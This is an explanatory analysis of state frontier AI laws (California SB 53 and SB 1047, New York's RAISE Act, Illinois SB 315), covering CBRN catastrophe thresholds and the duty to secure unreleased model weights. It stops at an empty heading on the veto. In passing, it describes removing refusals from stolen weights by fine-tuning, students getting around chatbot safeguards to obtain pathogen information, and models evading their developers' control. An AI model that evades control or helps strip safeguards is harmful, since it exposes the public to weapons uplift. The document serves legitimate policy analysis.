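# State frontier AI laws on chemical and biological catastrophe and the security of unreleased model weights

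## What are unreleased model weights, and which state laws protect them?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. All three laws treat a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon as one route to catastrophe. They also require the largest developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which must describe how they manage such risks and protect their models' weights from theft. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

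### What the holder of a copy can do

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. The program converts a user's question into numbers, passes them through the network's layers, multiplying by the weights at each layer, and turns the result into the next piece of text. It then repeats the process for each new piece. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes weights as parameters that scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons. California's SB 53, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. New York and Illinois copied this definition.

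Training a model can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and it produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Everything the model has learned is in those files, so a copy on someone else's machines works as well as the original. Running the copy also requires the program that runs the model, or enough knowledge of the network's layout to write one, and suitable hardware, which for the largest models means a rack of servers. These cost very little compared with training. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it has no way to take the copy back.

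Most of the ways developers limit what people can do with a model depend on the model staying on the developer's own servers. Developers can monitor usage because every question passes through those servers, where software and staff can look for someone who keeps asking about growing a pathogen. They can't monitor a person running a copy on private hardware, and banning that person's account doesn't stop them from using the copy. Many developers also use filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers, but a thief can run the model without them.

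Refusals work differently, because the model learns them in training and they are stored in the weights. A stolen model will at first decline the same requests as the original, but its new owner can fine-tune it, which means adjusting the weights by training on additional data. The same sort of training that taught the model to refuse can teach it to stop refusing. The definition of a post-training modification in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered this kind of change, including "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior". The stolen copy also never receives the fixes the developer later makes to the model's safeguards.

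### From weapons to weights

The argument for putting weight security into a law about catastrophe is that a model may help someone make a weapon that can kill large numbers of people, and theft of the weights removes the developer's safeguards that limit that help.

No legislature made the argument in quite that form, but its parts appear in the texts. On weapons, SB 1047's findings warned that future AI might enable the creation and spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. SB 53's findings mention only "biological attacks", alongside AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and the corresponding finding in the amended RAISE Act gives no examples, though all three enacted laws include CBRN weapons in their definitions of catastrophe. On safeguards, a developer's framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations and how it reviews whether they are adequate before deploying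 a model or using it extensively in-house. On theft, SB 1047 was the most explicit. It counted theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release or "escape" of the weights as a safety incident if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, the bill's term for catastrophe. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its development, use and deployment, which suggests that a model can pose a risk even when it is not in use.

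The public-safety argument for securing weights depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model, which has to be measured for each model. If a model helps a would-be poisoner no more than a good library would, stealing it loses the developer money but does the public little harm. The argument also depends on the model's safeguards working. If a patient user can talk the public version into giving the same help, a thief gains little by stealing the weights. Weight security therefore matters most for dangerous models whose safeguards work.

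An unreleased model may be a version that has not yet been through safety training, or a finished model that the developer has decided not to offer. Anyone who steals the first kind does not have to remove its refusals, because it has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests.

The enacted laws all use the same wording, under which a developer's practices must "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". None of them defines "unreleased", which most naturally means that the developer has not made the weights available for others to download. On that reading, the weights behind a commercial chatbot are unreleased however many people use it, because customers receive answers and never the files. The term could also be read more narrowly, to exclude the weights of any model the public can already use. SB 53 elsewhere requires developers to publish the "release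 date" of each new model, and release there seems to include opening a chatbot to the public. But in the security provision "unreleased" describes the weights, not the model, and it would be hard to explain why protection would lapse on the day a model went on sale.

### Open release and distillation

Some developers deliberately publish their weights for anyone to download, and then have no secret left to protect. The technical result is the same as theft: outsiders hold copies, the developer cannot monitor or ban them, and anyone with the skill can train the refusals away. The legal treatment is quite different, because none of the enacted laws forbids open release. Under SB 53, deploying a frontier model includes making it available to a third party for copying, so a developer who publishes such a model's weights must publish a transparency report no later than the release.

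The two cases differ in who chooses which model gets out. A developer planning an open release can test the model first and withhold it if it looks too dangerous, but a thief may well prefer a model that was withheld for that reason. Any rule on weight security has a limited effect, though, because once someone openly releases an equally capable model, securing the closed one no longer keeps that ability from anyone. Securing weights therefore only delays access to the ability, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

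Distillation does not require a copy of the weights. Someone with an ordinary account asks a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The second model has its own weights and part of the original's ability. Even perfect security for the original weights would not prevent this, because the distiller uses only the model's outputs. The defenses that help are monitoring usage and closing suspicious accounts, which do not work against someone who has stolen a copy of the weights.

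According to CSIS, the RAISE Act as first passed by New York's legislature covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing power, probably because of DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The provision would have regulated the makers of distilled models without banning distillation. CSIS also notes that it would not have covered a small, powerful model built by another technique. New York dropped the reference to distillation when it rewrote the Act.

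### Which texts are law

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day, according to the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. Newsom also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which was published in June 2025 and emphasized transparency.

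That same month, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, but California enacted its law first. Wiener had introduced a new and much lighter bill, SB 53, which adopted key elements of the expert report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the bill history in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire 2025 article and replaces it with one that closely follows California's, including the wording on unreleased weights. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026,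 according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Much of the older commentary describes provisions that no longer exist or never took effect, so readers need to check which version of the text it covers. The following describes the law as of 6 December 2026.

| Text | Standing | Weight-security duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, never law | Never |
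| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Repealed by the 2026 rewrite | History only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect at the start of 2027, but its section on frameworks, which include weight security, begins a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement and the whistleblower protections among the duties that start in 2027. The delay probably matters little in practice, since a developer large enough to fall under the Illinois law is likely already writing a framework for California.

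Other states may follow. As of June 2026, CSIS had found similarly structured bills at earlier stages in Michigan and Massachusetts. SB 53 is still California's main frontier AI law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two other California laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit.

### Who has to comply

All three enacted laws use the same two tests, one for the model and one for the company. A frontier model is a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses, that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A set of linked machines that just met SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, would reach that threshold in between eleven and twelve days at full speed.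 Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to write a framework, so only they have a duty to describe and follow practices for securing weights. Because the company test is based on revenue rather than investment, a company that had raised billions to train a frontier model but had sold very little would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but these laws would let it decide how to secure the weights.

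New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The rewritten act uses California's revenue test instead. California's own definitions may also change. The California Department of Technology must review them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it took public comments until June 2026, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

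## How do the laws use chemical and biological weapons to define catastrophe?

Developers write their weight-security practices into a document about catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term affects how much protection a model seems to need. California, New York and Illinois share one definition. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed used an older term, critical harm, which differed in its numbers and purpose.

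A critical harm is an event, such as a nerve-gas attack that kills hundreds of people, while a catastrophic risk is the chance of such an event. Both older texts would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enacted laws don't forbid developers to create a catastrophic risk, and each large frontier developer sets its own limit on that risk in its framework.

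The table compares the wording of SB 1047, the first RAISE text, and the shared definition. The SB 1047 text is from AGORA, the RAISE text is from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the California text of the shared definition is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Element | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, 2025 version | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 |
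|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| CBRN ground | Creating or using a weapon | Creating or using a weapon | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Human toll | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Property damage | None for CBRN; at least $500 million for cyberattack or autonomous crime | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
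| Causal link | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
| Other grounds | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure, autonomous crime, harms of comparable severity | Autonomous crime | Autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, evading control |
| Exclusion for public information | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exclusion for lawful federal activity | No | No | Yes |

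The three enacted laws share a column because the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled bill and the New York State Senate's rewritten act both repeat California's definition and exclusions, changing only the numerals and punctuation. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, also treats the three definitions as consistent.

### Counting casualties and damage

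The enacted laws count deaths and serious injuries together. Ten deaths and 41 serious injuries pass the threshold, and so do 51 serious injuries with no deaths. None of the laws defines a serious injury. An attack that seriously injured 75 people would count today, but under the first RAISE text it would have counted only if it also did at least $1 billion in damage.

Under SB 1047, a cyberattack could qualify through financial damage alone, but a CBRN weapon had to cause mass casualties, a term the bill left undefined. A radiological device that made a port unusable but killed nobody would not have qualified under the weapons ground, though the bill's catch-all for comparably severe harms might have covered it. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, asked for property damage to count in CBRN cases too, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's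 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early draft. SB 1047 never included that change, but the RAISE Act and the enacted laws all apply their property threshold to every ground.

Under the enacted laws, property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count, however large. The theft of model weights by human hackers is not a catastrophe on its own, even if the weights are intangible property worth more than $1 billion, because the incident has to involve the model doing one of the listed things.

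### Risk, contribution and the single incident

A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". Lawyers ordinarily call a result foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, and material if it is important enough to affect a decision. The statutes don't set a probability for either term or give a method for weighing the likelihood of harm against its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of helping to start an epidemic might well be material, while the same chance of an attack that injures 51 people might not be.

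The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the deaths, injuries or damage. The older texts use "enable", which means to make an attack possible, or at least much easier. Contribution is a looser requirement, since a model could contribute to an attack that its user would have managed without it, only later. "Materially" excludes trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a plan. There is also an exclusion for harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model itself didn't materially contribute. If a chatbot wrote the menus for a program that controls laboratory equipment, and a poisoner used the equipment, the chatbot's part would probably be too small to count.

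All the harm must arise from a "single incident", a limit that neither older text applied to weapons. Unrelated events therefore can't be added together, so six poisonings by six unconnected people, each injuring ten, don't make a catastrophe. An epidemic from one release probably counts as a single incident, however long it lasts, because every death traces back to that release. It is harder to classify six attacks in different cities by one person using a batch of poison made with a model's help. The statutory phrase is a single incident "involving a frontier model" that provides the assistance. The definitions leave unclear whether the incident is the assistance, in which case the six attacks count together, or whether each attack is a separate incident.

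### What the exclusions remove

The laws exclude some risks, however large. The widest exclusion covers information in a model's output if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from another source. SB 1047's version of this exclusion applied if an ordinary person could reasonably obtain the information. The enacted laws drop this ordinary-person test, so a developer could perhaps rely on a publicly accessible specialist monograph that few people would find or understand.

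In another respect the newer wording is stricter, because the other source can't be a foundation model. Under SB 1047, a developer could have pointed to a smaller chatbot, below the bill's size threshold, that already gave the same answer. Under the enacted laws, a developer can't rely on a competitor's general-purpose model, even if anyone can download it and it gives the answer word for word. To argue that the downloadable model leaves a thief with little to gain, the developer would have to rely on the terms "material" or "materially contribute".

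The enacted laws also exclude risk from the lawful activity of the federal government. For example, a federal laboratory that uses a frontier model to study how a pathogen spreads, in order to prepare vaccines, creates no catastrophic risk under these laws. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or the activity of foreign governments. To rely on it, a contractor would have to argue that its work was the federal government's activity. The exclusion might not apply if someone stole weights from a federal laboratory, because the danger would then come from the thief.

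Both exclusions were added late to SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists them among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Another change merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The grounds that have nothing to do with weapons

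The enacted laws require any one of three grounds, the first of which is CBRN assistance. The second is conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, if that conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The same casualty and damage thresholds apply to all three.

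Unlike the other grounds, the weapons ground applies even when a human is fully in charge. The definition covers someone who asks a model for help at every stage of making a nerve agent, but probably not someone who asks for the same help with hacking a power grid, because a human is directing the attack. SB 1047 would have covered that hacker because it counted a model that provided "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The difference matters a great deal for weight security because the plainest reason to fear theft is that someone will use the stolen model as a tool. In the enacted laws, CBRN weapons are the only kind of deliberate misuse that clearly counts while the person stays in control.

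### Can anyone measure "expert-level assistance"?

None of the laws defines the phrase. It might mean help as good as a human specialist would give, or help that lets an amateur do what only specialists could do before. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. For example, it might answer a virologist's questions correctly, but an amateur who has never handled a cell culture might still fail to grow one with its help.

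The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection focused more on amateurs than on experts. In its analysis, the committee wrote that each listed harm involves a capability that would once have required expert knowledge. In its example, a search engine might point someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine the information and guide the user in making a previously unknown one. The committee took this approach from the expert report that followed the veto of SB 1047. That report advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk that foundation models add to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

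The committee's main evidence on biology is a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used several chatbots for an hour. The students got around the safeguards, identified four potential pandemic pathogens, and obtained protocols for synthesizing them and the names of DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The committee concluded that chatbots could lower the barriers to sensitive knowledge. But assessing marginal risk requires a comparison with what people can do without chatbots, and the committee's account mentions no second group of students with only a search engine. Nobody in the exercise tried to make anything, either. The exercise shows that the chatbots would provide this information, but gives little indication of how much they added to the risk.

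An early draft of SB 1047 was clearer about the comparison. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the draft defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could be used to cause a listed harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. That amounts to a definition of uplift, and it implies an experiment that compares how far some people get with the model and how far others get with the usual resources. The final bill dropped the phrase, and the enacted laws don't include it.

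The same draft counted abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The enacted definition doesn't say whether to judge a model with its refusals working or with them trained away. Testing with the refusals in place makes sense for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, but it would be a mistake when assessing the risk of theft, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

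Researchers can measure whether a novice completes a harmless stand-in for a step in making a weapon, but no laboratory test can produce a casualty count. Estimating deaths from such a result requires assumptions about materials, delivery, weather and luck. The Future of Life Institute complained that SB 1047's threshold of $500 million in damage would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing", and the same is true of a threshold of 50 victims. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, went further and said that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction". That seems too strong, because insurers and emergency planners also estimate losses from events that haven't happened, and their estimates are useful even when they are rough.

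In practice, the enacted laws leave the measuring to the developer, whose framework must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Two companies could therefore test the same ability, set different thresholds and disagree about whether a model's help is expert-level, without either breaking the law.

### Storage, and the person who intervenes

The word "storage" brings security into the enacted definition. A stored model can contribute to a weapon only if someone takes it out, lawfully or otherwise, or if it somehow gets out by itself, so theft is the most natural explanation for the word. Older texts also included it. The first RAISE text counted harm from a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model, and SB 1047 excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had not caused or materially enabled.

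The first RAISE text also covered harm inflicted by another person, such as someone who had stolen the model. That harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

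That clause made security part of the definition of catastrophe. If a developer left its weights on a poorly protected server and a terrorist group copied them, better security could have prevented the harm, so the third condition was met. If a foreign intelligence service broke through defenses that no company could reasonably have improved, the harm was not a critical harm under the Act, regardless of the number of deaths. The second condition could be even harder to satisfy, because a theft followed by a successful weapons project may be foreseeable but not probable.

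New York removed the clause when it rewrote the Act, and neither California nor Illinois has one. The rewritten Act preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm. But the thief's choices don't exclude the risk from the enacted definition, which depends on whether the developer's storage of the model would materially contribute to the harm and whether that was foreseeable.

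### Four cases

Suppose a foreign government's hackers copy a model's weights and the government's weapons programme uses them to design a biological weapon. The enacted definition fits this case reasonably well. Storage of the weights made the copying possible, the model provides the assistance, and the exclusion for governments covers only the federal government. The victims don't have to be in California, or even in the United States. The requirement of a material contribution is harder to meet. A national programme may already employ specialists, and if the model saves them a few weeks, a developer could argue that it contributed nothing material. The developer would find it harder to dispute that the help was "expert-level", at least if the term describes the quality of the help, since advice from one expert to another is still expert advice. The programme might also build the weapon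 and never release it. That would not be a critical harm under the older texts, which required casualties or damage, but it could still involve a catastrophic risk, which exists before anyone is hurt.

If a model repeats a protocol that is already on a public website, the exclusion applies and there is no catastrophic risk from that information. The answer is less clear if the model takes published steps scattered over 40 papers, puts them in order, fills in the quantities and corrects the errors, because the finished protocol isn't public even though each piece is. "Substantially similar form" suggests comparing the whole with the whole, in which case the exclusion fails. The search-engine example supports this reading, since the committee treated the combining of information as the new danger. A developer could reply that every fact was available to anyone who looked, and no court has yet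 chosen between the readings. The exclusion also covers only information, and a model that diagnoses a failed experiment from a photograph gives the user help that no published page contains. The first RAISE text had no exclusion, so the argument would have been about whether the model materially enabled the harm.

An attack that injures 40 people falls below the threshold in every text that sets a numerical casualty threshold. It could still qualify through property damage, since decontaminating a large building or transport system is expensive, but the damage would have to exceed $1 billion. SB 1047 is the only text under which 40 injuries might have been enough, because "mass casualties" had no lower limit and "casualties" ordinarily includes the wounded. However, the enacted laws define catastrophe in terms of risk, and the outcome of one attack doesn't determine how large the risk was.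 If an agent that injured 40 people outdoors on a windy day would have injured hundreds in a closed room, the 40 injuries are good evidence that a catastrophic risk existed. Reporting duties follow separate rules, and some apply at a single injury.

The enacted laws don't cover specialised biological design models, which are trained on genetic sequences or protein structures to propose new ones. Under these laws, a frontier model has to be general-purpose, so a model that only designs proteins doesn't qualify, no matter how much computing power went into it. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text had no such requirement and would have covered any AI model above their thresholds for computing power and cost, including a biological design model.

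This gap is particularly awkward for California. In his veto message, Newsom faulted SB 1047 for missing smaller, specialized models, and a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint about small models months earlier. Yet SB 53 leaves out specialized models. The evidence on chemical weapons in the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came from a specialized model that SB 53 would not cover. In 2022, researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than any known agent.

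The definition could apply if a general-purpose model helped someone run the design tool, interpret the results and make the product, because harm caused by a frontier model combined with other software is excluded only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. California's whistleblower rules use a parallel but slightly broader definition of catastrophic risk. It covers any foundation model, including those below the computing threshold, so an employee of a frontier developer who works on managing such risks can report a danger from one of its smaller chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an earlier analysis of the bill, shows that the main definition also once covered all foundation models, though it would still have excluded a model that can only design proteins.

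## What security would California's vetoed SB 1047 have required?

SB 1047 would have directly required developers to secure their models, whereas the enacted laws rely on each developer's own framework. The requirement, in proposed section 22603(a)(1), applied to anyone who trained a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. In the copy of the bill on AGORA, the developer had to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" to prevent unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe changes to it after training.

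### The duty, phrase by phrase

Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed administrative, technical and physical protections, since someone who can't break into a server may still be able to bribe a person who works on it. Administrative protections govern what staff may do, such as who may open the model's files and whose approval an engineer needs to move them. Technical protections include encryption and software that detects when a model-sized amount of data starts leaving the network. Physical protections include locks, guards and cameras.

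The bill left the choice of measures to the developer, prescribing no particular way to attain adequate cybersecurity (*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill). The word "reasonable" was added late and is not in the June 2024 draft, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

The bill would have required developers to have these protections in place before they began to train a covered model. Training produces usable weights well before it ends, and developers save copies along the way in case a machine fails. A thief who took one of the later copies would have most of the finished model.

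The protections would also have had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen would have needed better protection than one that couldn't. Developers can't test a model before it exists, so they would have had to start from a forecast, probably based on their previous model, and correct it later. The bill would have required them to reevaluate their protections every year.

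Those risks included attacks by "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". According to Duncan (2016), members of the US Air Force coined "advanced persistent threat" in 2006 as an unclassified term for certain attackers that they could use in public. In *APT and why I don't like the term*, Duncan complains that security vendors have since made it a marketing buzzword. The bill defined it as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that can attack by several routes, including "cyber, physical, and deception". Such an adversary typically tries to establish itself inside an organization's computer systems and spread through them, to exfiltrate information or undermine the organization's work.

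SB 1047's definition covers nation-state attackers without naming them, because a foreign intelligence service meets every part of it. A rich enough criminal gang could also meet it, but few attackers other than intelligence services have the money and patience to plant an employee, tamper with a hardware delivery and hack a supplier in the same campaign.

SB 1047 would have required developers to consider advanced persistent threats when deciding which protections were appropriate, so they could not have planned only for amateur attackers. It would not have required them to defeat those threats. A developer that took foreign intelligence services seriously, paid for the protections a careful company would buy, and still lost its weights would have had a good defense in court.

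### Every copy the developer controlled

The duty covered the model and "all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software and copies modified without fine-tuning. The duty therefore applied to a backup in a rented data center and to the copy used to answer customers' questions.

These requirements would have applied whether or not the model had been released. A developer that published its weights would still have had to protect its own copies against tampering, since an intruder who altered them could remove the safeguards from a service that millions of people used.

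The March 2024 draft explicitly required protections against the theft, misappropriation, malicious use and "inadvertent release or escape" of model weights. The June amendments removed those words and added the reference to derivatives. The deletion probably did little to weaken the security requirement, because anyone who steals weights must first gain unauthorized access to them. The same amendments closed a loophole. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out, the earlier draft exempted derivative models from most of its requirements and treated any copy as a derivative, so a developer could have avoided those requirements by copying its model to another set of machines.

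The final definition had its own flaw, because it listed fine-tuned copies only if their fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy that an engineer had trained to stop refusing requests for a few thousand dollars, which is the copy a poisoner would want. This looks like a drafting error. Such a copy arguably remained a covered model in its own right, and in *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed defense of the bill, the blogger thezvi assumed that the original developer was responsible for cheap fine-tunes.

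### Who would have checked

In August 2024, Senator Wiener replaced the bill's requirement of "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty of "reasonable care". Calvin explains the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Reasonable care, the usual standard in lawsuits over accidents, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

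The bill listed four considerations for judging it, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol, a written plan that had to cover all its duties under the bill, including security
- how faithfully the developer followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk of critical harm

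These considerations applied to "reasonable care", while the security sentence called for "reasonable" protections, but a court would probably have asked much the same questions about both. The comparison with other developers would have put pressure on a company that lagged behind, but it would have done little if the whole industry's security was poor. Even thezvi listed this among the reasons to think the bill too weak.

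From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance, including on security. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and had to report any violations. The developer would have had to publish the report, with redactions to protect trade secrets, confidential information or public safety. The Future of Life Institute had called for independent audits so that large companies would not be "grading their own homework", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The June draft would have started audits two years later, in 2028, but would have barred developers from using or releasing a model without an auditor's certificate, a requirement the final bill dropped. SB 53 doesn't require audits, though Wiener predicted early in 2026 that they could return under California's next governor, according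 to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

SB 1047 would also have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement of compliance each year, send it to the Attorney General and explain how they had verified it. The statement would have had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. Earlier drafts required the executive to sign under penalty of perjury, but the August amendments removed that, leaving the existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. The statement would have been due only while a model was in commercial or public use or available for it. A developer that stored a model because it judged the model too dangerous to offer would still have had to secure it, but would not have had to submit the annual statement.

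SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including an expert in CBRN weapons, one in AI safety and one in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Members could not have had a financial interest in the companies the board regulated. California's Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules for auditors and yearly guidance for developers, both subject to the board's approval. The guidance could have explained how to meet the security duty in practice, but developers would only have had to "consider" it. The board's cybersecurity expert would therefore have had more influence through the audit rules, which could have specified what auditors should check.

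The Attorney General could have sued developers over violations and asked a court to order them to fix their security, but the bill reserved its largest fines for violations that caused or imminently threatened harm.

### Objections and amendments

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed, describing the language as "arguably overly vague" and noting how often the draft relied on reasonableness. thezvi replied that courts apply a reasonableness standard every day, and that the alternatives are a government checklist or liability for every harm regardless of fault. That overlooks another option, in which the law names a published security standard and a developer fulfills its legal duty by meeting it. SB 1047's guidance was close to this, but following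 it would not have guaranteed that a developer had fulfilled its duty.

*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that no company can keep a patient, well-funded attacker out of its network, and that the bill's security duty would punish developers for failing to do so while the vendors of their security software escaped blame. Commenters answered that the duty was to put appropriate protections in place, and that a theft would not by itself violate it. They were right about the text, and the post quoted a version without the word "reasonable". The writer replied that investigators would almost certainly blame the developer after any breach. That reply has some force, because defenses tend to look inadequate once someone has got through them. The post also pointed out that an auditor would be a good way in for an attacker,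 since employees readily open files their auditor sends.

Critics also complained that the duties began before anyone could know what a model could do. The March draft excused developers from the safeguards, including security, if they could rule out hazardous capabilities before training. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called this a catch-22 because developers had to train a model to test it but couldn't train it until they had the result. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that developers who couldn't rule out hazardous capabilities could still train the model if they put the safeguards in place. The Assembly committee found the exemption confusing and removed it in June. This eliminated the supposed catch-22 by extending the security duty to all covered models, even those without hazardous capabilities.

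Anthropic worried that a regulator would issue detailed instructions and enforce them before any harm had occurred. The August amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have issued such guidance. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic thought the audit rules still posed some of this problem.

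Developers who publish their weights feared that the bill would hold them responsible for copies they no longer controlled. The Chamber of Commerce objected in particular to the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. The June amendments limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control, a limit the security duty already had. The August amendments added that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an existing model would have no duties as its developer. That protected people who adapt open models more than the companies that publish them. The bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because testing had to consider what others might do to the model after release, the ban might well have prevented some open releases. thezvi accepted and defended this consequence.

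In a letter to Wiener that August, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and supported federal regulation. Wiener responded that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Payment Expert (2024) reported that Wiener agreed Congress should ideally act but doubted that it would. On national security, he cited support from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense. Their support shows that some people with experience of these threats wanted the bill, but not that a California court could judge defenses against foreign spies when much of the evidence about those spies is secret.

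The bill's safety and security requirements would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract, and developers would have had to consider federal guidance. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that seven companies, including OpenAI, had already promised the White House in July 2023 to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", wording close to that of the enacted laws. SB 1047 would have gone further than that promise, because its duty to protect weights also covered released models and the Attorney General could have enforced it.

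### The veto

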